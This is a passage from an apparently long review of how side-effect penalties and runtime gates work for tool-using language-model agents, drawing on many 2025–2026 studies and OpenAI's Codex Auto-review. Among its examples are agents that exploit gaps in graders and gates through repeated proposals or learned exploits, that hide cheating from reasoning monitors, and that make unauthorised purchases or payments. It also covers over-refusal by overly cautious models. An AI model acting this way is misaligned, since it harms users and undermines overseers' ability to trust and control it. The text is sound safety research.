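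A difference of five calls in the table could easily be chance, because a related method made 16 unconfirmed calls with one random seed and 53 with another. Even the main comparison, 7 calls against 24, comes from a single training run, but the same pattern appeared in other models.

### Tool names or more action?

Kovalenko and Redchych think the habit of asking became tied to the names of the office tools. During standard training, the model received each tool's name, description and parameters, but not its effect. It could learn to ask before deleting a calendar event without learning that placing an order is the same kind of action. They cite earlier work in which models came to rely too heavily on the naming conventions in their training data. The experiment with renamed tools only weakly supports this explanation, since the improvement was small. Kovalenko and Redchych argue that the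 experiment changed too few names, and propose renaming every tool in every rollout or adding a third set of tools.

A simpler explanation is that fine-tuned models act more often and so have more chances to act without permission. The results for three other models make this plausible.

| Model | Unconfirmed calls, before → after | Success in the shop, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 → 45 | 12.6% → 53.6% |
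| Phi-4-mini | 2 → 6 | 13.9% → 39.7% |
| Falcon3-3B | 2 → 39 | 8.2% → 35.4% |

Before training, these models could do little in the shop. Phi-4-mini made between 0.15 and 0.34 calls per task across EffectWorld, too few for many unauthorised purchases. After training it made 1.96 calls per shop task, so part of the rise in unauthorised purchases probably comes from acting more. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), training with GRPO on tool-use tasks steadily raised a model's reward but also made it more likely to attempt a tool call when no suitable tool was available.

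Increased activity explains less of the rise in unconfirmed destructive calls for Qwen3-4B. The original version already completed 74.4% of the shop tasks and made more unnecessary calls than the fine-tuned one. The version trained to decline when a tool was missing made 0.37 fewer calls per task than the standard fine-tuned model, yet its unconfirmed destructive calls rose to 42. This model seems to have become less likely to confirm before making a destructive call. The share of destructive calls that followed a confirmation would be a better measure than the raw count, which can rise just because a model does more.

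A count of zero violations can also be misleading. After the same training to decline, Falcon3-3B committed no violations in the shop, but it made almost no calls and completed only 17.4% of the tasks.

EffectWorld is only indirect evidence about penalties in a reinforcement-learning reward, because all of its models learned from fixed examples or pairs. A model trained with a reward penalty would try the unconfirmed purchase itself and lose reward for it, which might teach a more general lesson. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest using their verifier as a reward in future work. A reward would not remove the problem of hidden effects, though. If the training tasks contain only office tools, a model can avoid the penalty just as well by learning which tool names to be careful with.

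### Reward penalties on unfamiliar tasks and tools

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) penalise the particular action that broke a rule instead of lowering the score of the whole rollout. They tested this on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, where penalised actions included recursive deletion and dropping a database. A model trained with the penalty committed 0.66 violations per task, compared with 3.71 for one trained only on task success. It also took about 13 productive actions per task instead of 4, so the drop in violations did not come from doing less. Both models solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so it is unclear how the penalty would affect a more capable agent. In simpler simulations of system administration and customer service, the penalty nearly eliminated violations on new tasks while success stayed high. These results support transfer to new tasks, but TerminalBench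 does not test transfer to new tools because the tool is always the shell.

The closest direct test of a reward penalty on new tools is by Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*. Their penalty depends on how much more authority an agent uses than its task needs:

excess = max(authority used − authority needed, 0)

The training environment calculates this separately for six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching external systems, reading secrets, affecting many things at once and leaving lasting changes. Each task comes with a reviewed limit for each kind. An agent asked to read a bug report and suggest a fix needs no authority to write, so editing the code counts as excess. If the task is to copy information into a database, writing is allowed. Leaving out some smaller terms, the reward is

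R = 0.60 × success + 0.20 × evidence − 0.20 × excess − 0.75 × blocked actions

where evidence measures whether the agent gathered enough information to justify its answer. A completed task with full evidence earns 0.80, and one blocked action with a severity of 1 removes nearly all of that.

Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 simulated tasks with a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. They then tested it on 500 new tasks, including 200 from task families excluded from training. One excluded family used unfamiliar tools that the agent reached through the Model Context Protocol. In the table, a safe success is a completed task with enough evidence, no forbidden changes and no excess authority.

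| Test | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 new tasks | Safe successes | 64.4% | 98.5% |
| Excluded task families | Safe successes | 689 of 1,020 | 1,020 of 1,020 |
| Excluded family with unfamiliar tools | Safe successes | 220 of 440 | 440 of 440 |
| Outside benchmark of over-powerful tools | Unnecessary use of a powerful tool | 45.2% | 45.0% |

The perfect score on unfamiliar tools is limited evidence that the penalty carries over, because those tools ran in the same sandbox and under the same conventions as the training tools. Most of the gain also came from completing tasks properly. In 2,896 attempts across all 500 tasks, safe successes rose by 988, while cases of excess authority fell by only 109, from 132 to 23.

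Tu and Tu also trained three versions with different random seeds and chose the best one using 206 of the same 500 tasks. It scored 97.6% on that subset, compared with about 86% for each of the other two. Those two were unstable and sent malformed arguments to some of the unfamiliar tools.

The last row shows results on an outside benchmark by Yang and colleagues, in which ordinary tools fail temporarily, tempting the agent to use more powerful ones. The penalty made no measurable difference there by default. When the instructions asked for the least powerful tool that would work, the rate fell to 41.2% for the original model and 37.9% for the trained one. Tu and Tu interpret this to mean that the learned behaviour works in a familiar interface but needs explicit instructions elsewhere. The lack of effect could also come from the unfamiliar situation, because temporary errors were rare in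 the original training.

Further training on 400 tasks, half of them modelled on this benchmark, reduced the rate to 38.1% without the instructions and 26.7% with them. More varied training therefore helps, but the designer must foresee the kind of situation the agent will face. Even in the familiar interface, when Tu and Tu replaced the long training instructions with a single line, cases of excess authority doubled from 0.73% to 1.46%, though safe success hardly changed.

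### Training an agent when to refuse

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) tested reinforcement learning for safety more broadly. Its method, MOSAIC, trains an agent to make a plan, check it for risks when necessary, and then either act or refuse. A language model compares four rollouts of the same task in pairs, and each rollout receives one point for each win and half a point for each tie. GRPO then trains the agent on these scores and on smaller terms for correct formatting and length. The reward does not include any measured side effect.

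The training tasks came from one safety benchmark with 349 simulated environments. Agarwal and colleagues then tested the agents, without further training, on other benchmarks with different tools and threats. The table shows results for harmful requests, for attacks that insert malicious instructions into the prompt, and for ordinary tasks.

| Model | Harm score, before → after | Successful attacks, before → after | Ordinary tasks completed, before → after |
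|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 55% → 42% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 46% → 29% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 19% → 28% | 78% → 91% |

The training clearly affected behaviour with unfamiliar tools, but the direction depended on the model. All three models started with different harm scores and finished at 0.08 or 0.09. Phi-4 was originally so cautious that it refused 43% of harmless requests in one test. After training it refused 19%, but it also became easier to attack. Adding safety training to an already cautious agent could therefore make it less safe on unfamiliar tools.

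The form of the reward also affected transfer. Qwen2.5-7B refused 87% of harmful requests when the language-model judge compared pairs of rollouts in training, but 79% when it scored each rollout separately. Attacks succeeded 42% of the time with pairwise comparison and 51% with separate scores. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a single score often fails to distinguish an agent that refuses immediately from one that stops only after taking unsafe steps. A penalty on measured side effects might capture that difference better than a judge's overall score, but they did not test one. Their benchmarks mostly concern malicious requests, attacks and privacy, so they provide little evidence about accidental damage during a legitimate task.

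Safety training can transfer more evenly than this. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on for a frozen model on one set of tools, and it kept the attack success rate below 7% on eight unfamiliar sets. They used supervised training and tested malicious requests spread over several messages, so this result is also indirect.

### What survives later training

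In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four small models for safety and then for helpfulness. The tasks came from ToolEmu, the benchmark of accidental risks that Wang and colleagues used to test SafeMCP. In one task, which is close to the disk-space example, the user's disk is almost full, and the agent should delete files to free as much space as possible without removing important ones. Language models scored each rollout from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

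All four models were unsafe at the start because they tended to act at the first opportunity. Asked to increase a patient's medication without being told the new dose, one model guessed a dose and changed the record. After safety training, it asked for the dose instead. Plaut measured how much of this kind of improvement survived the later training with

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

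where S_safe is the safety score after safety training alone, S_help the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_both the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. If the three scores were 2.4, 1.4 and 2.24, for example, persistence would be 0.84/1.0, or 84%.

That was also the average in the experiments, and results for individual models and settings ranged from 64% to 105%. When safety training came second, it removed nearly all of the earlier gains in helpfulness. The persistence of the safety gains is surprising because, as Plaut notes, earlier studies found that later training easily weakened chat models' refusals of harmful requests, sometimes even when the new data was harmless.

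Plaut used DPO, so the experiments do not show how long the effect of a reward penalty would last. He also split the tasks at random into 72 for training and 72 for testing, so the same tools could appear in both halves. And he could not rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo much.

Across all the training configurations, models that became safer usually became less helpful (R² = 0.77). Training for both at once did not avoid this trade-off, even though some of the training examples were both safe and helpful. With the same trade-off, the disk-space agent would ask more often instead of learning to find and delete only the cache.

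Tu and Tu's additional training is weaker evidence that the penalty's effect lasts. Safe success on their original 500 tasks stayed at almost 99% after training on 400 further tasks, but half of those 400 came from the original training set, and the reward still included the penalty. A more demanding test would continue training with a reward for only speed and task success, then measure the agent's side effects.

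### Rules based on effect labels

A runtime gate can apply a rule, such as asking the user before any destructive call, to a new tool without any training. If the developer of the shop's ordering tool labels it destructive, the gate will ask before the first purchase, whatever the tool is called. In EffectWorld, such a gate would have caught all 24 unconfirmed calls, because the verifier used the same labels to identify them. Kovalenko and Redchych did not test this gate, so its effect on task success is unknown. Only adding the labels to the tool descriptions had much less effect, because the model could still ignore them.

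The gate is only as reliable as the labels:

| Tool | Label | What the gate does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place an order | Destructive | Asks the user | The user decides |
| Place an order | Read-only, by mistake | Allows the call | The agent may spend money without permission |
| Place an order | None | Asks, if it assumes the worst | The user decides |
| Search for products | None | Asks, if it assumes the worst | An unnecessary interruption |

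The Model Context Protocol's default is to treat unlabelled tools as unsafe. A gate that treated them as safe would interrupt less often but would allow purchases made with unlabelled tools. The gate in *POLAR* also needs someone to describe how to undo a new tool's effects, or it will block even easily reversed changes.

Gates that rely on a trained model to predict risk, such as DreamGuard, can also become less accurate in unfamiliar conditions. A fixed rule over labels avoids this, but it treats every call to a given tool the same way.

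Labels can also reduce the work of designing a training penalty. In one of Li and Shi's experiments, three general rules replaced all the handwritten ones. The rules used only the environment's error codes and a tag for each tool, indicating, for example, whether it observes or changes something. The agent learned almost as efficiently as it had with the handwritten rules. A designer could use such tags to include a new tool in the next round of training, but the agent would still need that training.

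Training the model further does not change a fixed gate, although a model that proposes more destructive actions will trigger it more often. The gate is also easier to correct. If a shop changes its search tool so that it reserves the product, a new label makes the gate ask before running the tool, starting with the next call. A trained model may adapt less readily to new information. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) reversed the order in which two tools had to run and stated the new order in the documentation. Models trained by imitation and models trained by reinforcement learning both performed much worse, and often kept to the order they had learned.

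## How does each version interact with reward hacking?

A side-effect penalty can limit the damage from reward hacking, because many ways of exploiting a faulty task reward also disturb things the task did not require changing. For example, an agent rewarded for freeing disk space might delete the user's notes. The penalty discourages this even if the designer never thought of notes.

The penalty gives no protection against hacks that change very little. Suppose the grader relies partly on the agent's own report, and an agent that frees no space but reports a large figure scores 0.65 on average. The false report has no side effect, so it scores 0.65 at every λ. Clearing the cache scores 0.7 − 0.1λ, which falls below 0.65 once λ exceeds 0.5. If the false report were not an option, the agent would clear the cache at any λ between 0.375 and 7. The false report shortens that range to between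 0.375 and 0.5, and is the best option at any higher λ. The penalty therefore still needs a fairly accurate task reward, although its purpose is to limit the harm from an inaccurate one.

### Offsetting and interference

An agent can also exploit the penalty itself, since it is part of the measured reward. The agent can undo a good result to get back to the baseline (offsetting), as with the vase on the conveyor belt. It can also prevent changes that other people or processes would have made (interference), as with the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues tested for both.

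In the vase test, the agent received a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasted 20 steps. If the penalty under the inaction baseline is 1 point for each step the vase is intact, and 15 steps remain, an agent that leaves the vase off the belt ends with 35 points. An agent that puts it back after two steps ends with about 48, and the vase breaks.

The table shows what agents did with a relative-reachability penalty that discounts distant states.

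| Baseline | Vase test | Sushi test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Leaves the vase in safety | Takes the sushi off the belt |
| Inaction | Puts the vase back on the belt | Leaves the sushi alone |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the vase in safety | Leaves the sushi alone |

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best for each combination, so a badly chosen weight does not explain the failures. On a scale from 0 (the faulty behaviour) to 1 (the desired behaviour), agents with no penalty scored 0.98 in the vase test and 0.8 in the sushi test. Agents whose penalty used the wrong baseline scored 0 in both tests, so the penalty caused a fault that agents mostly did not have without it.

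Offsetting also depends on the distance measure. It disappeared when relative reachability counted only losses and ignored how long it takes to reach a state. The agent can always put the vase back, so removing it incurred no penalty for the agent to offset. But this penalty also leaves out every other change the agent could reverse, such as moving the user's files to the wrong folder.

A language-model agent could face the same incentive to offset. Suppose a scheduled cleanup will delete the user's notes tonight, and the user asks the agent to move them somewhere safe. If the agent is rewarded as soon as the notes are in the new folder and the penalty uses an inaction baseline, the agent gains by moving them back afterwards. Checking the task only at the end removes most of this incentive, because an agent that undoes its work then loses the reward. But the same penalty also encourages an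 agent to delete temporary files it created along the way, which it should normally do.

The stepwise baseline avoided both faults in these tests, but it can miss damage when doing nothing would itself cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent pays no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. A similar problem could arise when an agent is halfway through moving a database to a new server. If stopping there would leave the data unusable, any smaller damage looks harmless by comparison. Finishing the move would be a better baseline, but a designer would have to define such a default for each kind of task.

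### Doing less

An agent can reduce almost any penalty on change by acting less. Inaction is harder to notice than offsetting or interference because it improves the safety figures. In Kovalenko and Redchych's online-shop experiment, for example, one model trained to decline unsuitable requests committed no violations, but it had almost stopped calling tools.

One cause is a large λ, and another is rewarding every acceptable action as an achievement. *SiLR* analyses the second cause with an agent that manages a simulated power grid. Some lines are overloaded at the start, and the agent needs several adjustments to bring them all back within their limits. A checking program tries each proposed adjustment on a copy of the grid and rejects it if it overloads another line or makes an existing overload noticeably worse.

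Suppose the agent earns 0.5 for each adjustment that passes the check. Repairing the grid in three steps earns 1.5, but making eight useless adjustments earns 4.0, because an adjustment passes if it makes nothing worse. *SiLR*'s training also subtracted 0.05 per step and added 1 for a full repair. Adding those terms to this simple reward would narrow the gap, but the repair would still earn less (2.35) than the useless adjustments (3.6). *SiLR* fixes this by rewarding the measured reduction in overload, so an adjustment with no effect earns about 0.

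### Why training finds the gaps in a measure

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whatever the reason for the high score. Suppose a grader counts most deletions correctly but misses one unusual kind. With λ at 1, seven rollouts in a group of eight clear the cache and score 0.60. The eighth deletes the whole folder in the way the grader misses and scores the full 1.0. The mean is 0.65, so GRPO gives the deletion an advantage of about +2.65 and each careful rollout about −0.38.

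The updated model makes the uncounted deletion more often, so the deletion appears in more groups and receives more reinforcement. This can happen without the agent detecting the gap in the grader. A kind of deletion that appeared once in hundreds of rollouts at the start could be the usual one by the end, so the grader's accuracy before training poorly predicts its accuracy afterwards. The duplicate payment request that Abrich tested in AppWorld is a milder case because it only tied with the correct run.

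*SiLR* includes a small controlled experiment on reward hacking, using GRPO to train a simple policy instead of a language model. The policy had to clear two kinds of violation. Clearing the larger one pushed the other towards a point from which recovery was impossible, but the reward counted only how many violations the policy had cleared. After training, the policy recovered fully in 12% of cases, fewer than before training. Adding a penalty for worsening any remaining violation raised the recovery rate to 100%.

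That added term is a side-effect penalty, and it worked because it measured damage that the first reward left out. In a second version of the experiment, where the urgent violation was also the numerically smaller one, recovery was 80% with or without the penalty. It reached 100% only when the reward also gave each kind of violation equal weight.

The same pressure applies when a developer penalises signs of misbehaviour instead of the misbehaviour. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its monitored reasoning showed signs of cheating. With enough training, the signs largely disappeared, but much of the cheating continued.

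### Repeated proposals to a runtime gate

A gate added only after training has an advantage over a training penalty because the model was never rewarded for getting actions past the gate, so the gate's gaps have not influenced the weights. This advantage lasts only while the gate stays out of training. If the developer later trains the model on successful deployment sessions, those sessions will include the harmful actions that the gate missed.

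Even without training, the agent can propose another action after a block. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the gate returns a brief reason for the block, and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state. The gate in *MENTOR* (2026) returns the text of the rule that the call broke and a suggested alternative call. This feedback helps an agent that has made an honest mistake, but the gate must then judge the new proposal correctly too.

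Suppose a gate misses 10% of harmful actions and an agent makes five harmful proposals in a row. If the gate's errors are independent, the probability that at least one proposal passes is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

or 41%. To keep the figure for five proposals at 10%, the gate could miss only about 2.1% of them individually. It could also refer the task to the user after the second block, which would limit the probability to 19%.

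Independence is a strong assumption, and the true figure could be lower or higher.

| How the gate's errors are related | Probability that at least one of five passes |
|---|---|
| The gate misses either all five or none | 10% |
| The errors are independent | 41% |
| The miss rate rises from 10% to 30% in steps of 5 points | 68% |

The first row applies when an agent keeps making the same proposal to a fixed rule, because the rule gives the same verdict every time. The last row applies when an agent's revised proposals look less and less like the examples the designer used to test the gate. This can happen even when the agent is sincerely trying to fix the problem that made the gate reject its proposal.

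*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) argues that error rates measured without a gate may not hold once the gate is active. For a single decision that the gate cannot influence, a given false-alarm rate sets an exact lower limit on how many harmful actions the gate misses. Once blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, sessions recorded without the gate are not enough to find that limit. A designer then has to run the agent with the gate in place and measure how often harm gets through per task, because the rate per proposal can be misleading.

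Another attempt after a block can also improve the outcome. *SiLR* describes a gate as part of a search, since each block makes the agent look for another action at the same point. In its power-grid test, Qwen3-14B could make up to three proposals per step. It repaired the grid in 1 of 21 episodes without a gate, in all 21 with a gate that checked every overloaded line, and in at most 9 with a gate that checked only the total overload. The total-overload gate accepted the first adjustment that lowered the total, and the agent then often got stuck with some lines still overloaded. The gap between the gates was smaller on a larger set of 120 episodes, where the agent succeeded in all 120 with the per-line gate and in 96 with the total-overload gate. Both gates allowed further attempts, so the difference came from which proposals they accepted.

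### In-context reward hacking

An agent can start to behave more like a reward hacker during a single task, while its weights stay the same. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, calls this in-context reward hacking. It occurs when feedback from the world leads an agent to do better on its stated goal and cause more side effects along the way:

R(w₀) < R(wₙ) and S(w₀) < S(wₙ)

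Here w₀ and wₙ are the states of the world at the start and end, R measures success at the stated goal, and S measures harmful side effects.

In one of Pan's examples, a banking agent tries to pay a bill, but the account does not have enough money. The agent then looks for the user's other accounts and pays from one of them, although the user never authorised it. The agent learned from the error message only that its first approach had failed. It drew on general knowledge of how banking works to find the second, which is why Pan expects more capable models to show this behaviour in more settings.

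Pan tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ToolEmu, with a simulator that made up to three tool calls fail in each task. The agents often recovered and completed the task, but their violations tended to become more severe after each error. Part of this increase could reflect timing, since the most consequential actions may come late in a task. However, GPT-3.5 committed more violations when Pan raised the probability of errors, which makes that explanation less likely.

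In a second experiment, GPT-4 wrote Twitter posts about 100 news stories. In each round, it learned whether its latest post was more engaging than the previous best and then tried to improve on the winner. Over about ten rounds, the posts became more engaging and also more toxic. Telling the model to avoid toxicity weakened the effect but did not remove it. Among three Claude 3 models, the larger ones wrote more engaging and more toxic posts. These models are several generations old, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

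The result matters for runtime gates because a block is also a failed tool call. If a gate wrongly blocks the command that clears the cache, the agent still has to free some space and might delete old photos instead. The false alarm would then have led to a more harmful proposal than the original. This is an inference, since Pan studied ordinary software errors, not blocks. *MENTOR*'s suggested call might help because it gives the agent an acceptable way to continue.

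A training penalty may not prevent this either if tool calls rarely fail in the training environment. That is one possible reason Tu and Tu's penalty made no measurable difference on the benchmark of over-powerful tools.

### Agents that repeat a failed call

Small models often do the opposite and repeat a failed call. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office. Each test measured how likely the model was to write a tool call that was certain to fail, such as one missing a required argument, before and after the failure appeared in the prompt.

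After a call failed, its average probability among four candidate calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the text of the call accounted for 83% of the effect. The models were mostly copying text already in the prompt, so a clearer error message would have helped very little.

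The remedies that worked changed what the harness put in the prompt. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the problem removed 76% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls did not help. Deleting all trace of the failure led to the most repetition, with 2.6 times as many exact repeats, because it put the model back in the same position that had produced the failed call.

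If a gate has fixed rules, repeating the exact same call wastes time but adds no risk. If the gate is a language model, it might give a different verdict the second time, so each repeat is another chance for an error. The harness can avoid this by storing the first verdict and applying it to any identical call in the same state.

These findings are also evidence against the independence assumption, since earlier attempts influence later ones. Gumaan cites an analysis of coding agents in which assuming independence overstated the probability of at least one success in three tries by 17.4 percentage points. That analysis covered solving tasks rather than passing a gate, but the calculation has the same form.

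Larger agents may repeat themselves less. The effect was weaker in the larger models of each family that Gumaan tested at two or more sizes. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, so Gumaan does not treat it as a prediction. Feedback from a gate can also make an agent's choices more varied. In *ToolSafe* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter agent became less certain about its next words at risky steps when it received this feedback, but grew more certain as the task went on when it had no gate.

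### A gate that also runs during training

Developers can keep a gate active while the agent learns, which prevents damage during exploration. The idea is older than language-model agents. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues place a checker called a shield between a learning agent and its environment. They compute the shield in advance from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment.

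One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Once the agent opens the inlet valve, the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds, and up to 6 litres can flow in during that time. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, before any overflow is visible.

A shield can remove unsafe actions from the agent's options before the agent chooses. *MENTOR* applies a version of this to language models by changing next-token probabilities while the model writes a tool call. Alternatively, the shield can let the agent choose freely and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. The designer then has to decide what reward the agent should get for the unsafe choice.

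Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to reward an agent during training when a shield replaces its unsafe action with a safe one. The agent can receive a punishment, which teaches it to avoid the unsafe action without the damage occurring. Or it can receive the reward earned by the safe action, which gives it no reason to change. The shield has to stay on after training either way, because a punished agent may not have unlearned every unsafe action, and an agent rewarded for the replacement may have learned to choose unsafe actions routinely.

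### What a blocked action should cost

The disk-space task shows why this choice matters. Suppose the reward is the task score alone, and a gate replaces every attempt to delete the whole folder with clearing the cache. In a group of four rollouts, the agent tries to delete the folder twice, clears the cache once and asks the user once. The three rollouts that end with a cleared cache score 0.7 each and the one that asks scores 0, so the mean is 0.525. Trying to delete the folder therefore gets the same positive advantage as clearing the cache. Training makes both more likely, and if the agent later runs without the gate, deleting the folder destroys the user's notes.

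If each block subtracts p from the score, the two attempted deletions score 0.7 − p, which is 0.175 − 0.5p above the new mean. They become less likely only if p is above 0.35. With a smaller penalty, they still score above average in this group because asking the user scored 0.

A high cost causes a different problem, because the gate's mistakes become part of the reward. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which formal monitors raised false alarms in 29.3% of harmless runs. Suppose the gate wrongly blocks cache-clearing at that rate, and the agent then has to fall back on asking. The expected score for trying to clear the cache is

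0.707 × 0.7 − 0.293 × p

When p exceeds about 1.69, this falls below 0, the score for asking straight away. Above that value, training teaches the agent never to clear the cache, even though clearing it is right. Tu and Tu's reward, which also penalizes blocked actions, has a similar trade-off.

If the gate runs during training, missed actions affect training as well. A deletion that the gate doesn't detect scores the full 1.0, more than any action it detects and allows, and the block penalty doesn't apply because nothing was blocked. Training therefore puts the same pressure on the gate as on any other measure in the reward, which removes the advantage of keeping the gate out of the weight updates.

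### Human intervention in Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) combined blocking with a penalty. A person watched an agent learn an Atari game for about four and a half hours, blocked every action that would lead to a catastrophe, and replaced the agent's reward with a penalty each time. The researchers then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the rest of the training. The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong.

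In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents with blocking learned to play well without causing any catastrophes. Agents that received the penalty without blocking never stopped causing them, even in Pong, where the penalty was larger than anything the agent could win in an episode. The Pong agent with blocking also kept trying the forbidden move, about once every 80 episodes. It stopped only when the researchers switched off learning and made it always choose its most probable action. They concluded that the agent kept forgetting to avoid the move because, once it was avoiding it, it had no recent experience of the penalty.

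In the third game, Road Runner, the agent learned to exploit a gap in the gate. Dying on the first level counted as the catastrophe, but an agent that dies at the right moment can replay part of that level and earn more points than it would on the next. The classifier kept deaths rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent found a form of this exploit that the classifier did not recognise, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unguarded agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting the classifier's training labels and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20 but did not eliminate deaths.

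Human labour limits the method. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time needed as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ (rho) the number of observations for each catastrophe the agent attempts, and N the number of attempted catastrophes that the classifier needs to learn from. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to around 100,000, and collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days. A careful agent therefore provides very few of the examples that a learned gate needs.

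Later work in robotics has used human interventions as a reward signal. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one such method, RLIF, which gives the robot a negative reward when a person takes over. The person does not have to be an expert at the task or make good corrections, but if they often take over too early, the robot is penalized for actions that were fine.

### One checker as both gate and reward

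The closest test on a language-model agent is again in *SiLR*, which used its power-grid checker both as a gate and as a source of reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the nine hardest scenarios while the gate was active. A rejected proposal received a penalty of between 0.3 and 1, depending on how serious the worst remaining violation would have been. They compared three versions of the reward, which differed only in how they scored an accepted step that did not yet finish the repair. The table shows how often the agent repaired the grid with the gate on and with it removed.

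| Reward for an accepted step | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Measured improvement on each line | 95.6% | 84.4% |
| The same score for every step | 88.9% | 73.3% |
| Share of overloads cleared | 88.9% | 66.7% |

All three versions helped while the gate was on. With the gate removed, the two cruder rewards left the agent worse than before training, even though rejected proposals had reduced its reward throughout training. It had apparently learned to rely on the gate to catch its mistakes. The detailed reward left the agent better than before, but the 95% interval around its 84.4% result (71% to 92%) includes the untrained model's result. On 15 new scenarios, also without the gate, this agent succeeded in 14, compared with 9 for the untrained model.

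Even the best version did worse without the gate than with it, which agrees with the 2017 advice to leave the shield on. The power grid is an unusually favourable setting because the checker can calculate the exact result of every adjustment before it happens. A gate for email or shell commands would make more mistakes, which the model could learn to exploit during training. Developers could try training with one gate and deploying with another that works differently, so that the model never adapts to the second. *SiLR* and Saunders and colleagues used the same checker for training and deployment, so their results do not show how much this would help.

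## What happened when one coding agent had both?

In 2026, OpenAI trained the models behind Codex, its coding agent, to leave users' work alone, and also had a second agent review the riskiest actions before they ran. Neither protection follows the formula with λ exactly. The training rewarded one particular kind of restraint, without a general measure of distance from a baseline, and the gate used a language model's judgement instead of a numerical score. The case still shows how the two work together in daily use, and what can happen when a user turns the gate off.

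### A reward for leaving the user's edits alone

A coding agent often works in a folder where a person is editing the same files. OpenAI noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across such edits during a rollout. Vague requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can also lead an agent to run commands that permanently delete files or discard unsaved changes.

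OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained the model, released in February, not to undo users' edits. During reinforcement learning, a second model played the user and made edits that conflicted with the agent's work. The agent earned a reward if it did not revert them.

Rewarding restraint is equivalent to penalising its absence. If the bonus is b, the total score is

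task score + b × (1 if the edits survive, otherwise 0)
= task score + b − b × (1 if the agent reverts them, otherwise 0)

The constant b cancels in GRPO, which leaves a penalty of weight b for reverting the edits.

A penalty that used the files' state at the start of the rollout as its baseline would have encouraged the agent to revert the user's edits, just as a starting-state baseline encouraged the agent in the sushi test to take the dish off the belt. OpenAI's reward instead includes the user's edits among the things to preserve.

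OpenAI also added instructions to Codex's command-line program that tell the model to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing. Users of GPT-5.3-Codex therefore got the training and the prompt together, so its behaviour in use cannot show how much the training achieved alone.

### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

On a user's computer, Codex runs in a sandbox by default. It can read files, edit those in the project folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. Anything else needs the user's approval. Users can choose Full Access, which removes these limits.

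In April, OpenAI added a third option called Auto-review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frequent approval requests had made people less careful. Some approved commands they did not understand, and others switched to Full Access. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything. In an unverified post, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user reports turning on Full Access because the sandboxed agent could create files only by running Python scripts, and later finding about 240 gigabytes missing.

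Auto-review sends approval requests to a second agent instead of the user. According to the product documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, these include:

- commands that need permissions beyond the sandbox
- blocked network requests
- edits outside the permitted folders
- visits to new websites
- calls to outside tools that need approval, sometimes because of their effect labels

The reviewer sees a shortened transcript and the proposed action, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts without changing anything, though it rarely does. It also considers what the user asked for, so it can approve a risky deletion that the user explicitly requested.

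Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of 3, which is consistent with the roughly 200-fold reduction they report.

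The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests, so it rarely blocks the agent. But this rate doesn't show how well the reviewer detects dangerous requests, because nearly all real requests are harmless. To measure that, Trębacz and colleagues mostly used artificial test cases.

| Test | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as irreversible operations or weakened security | 90.3% | 9.7% |
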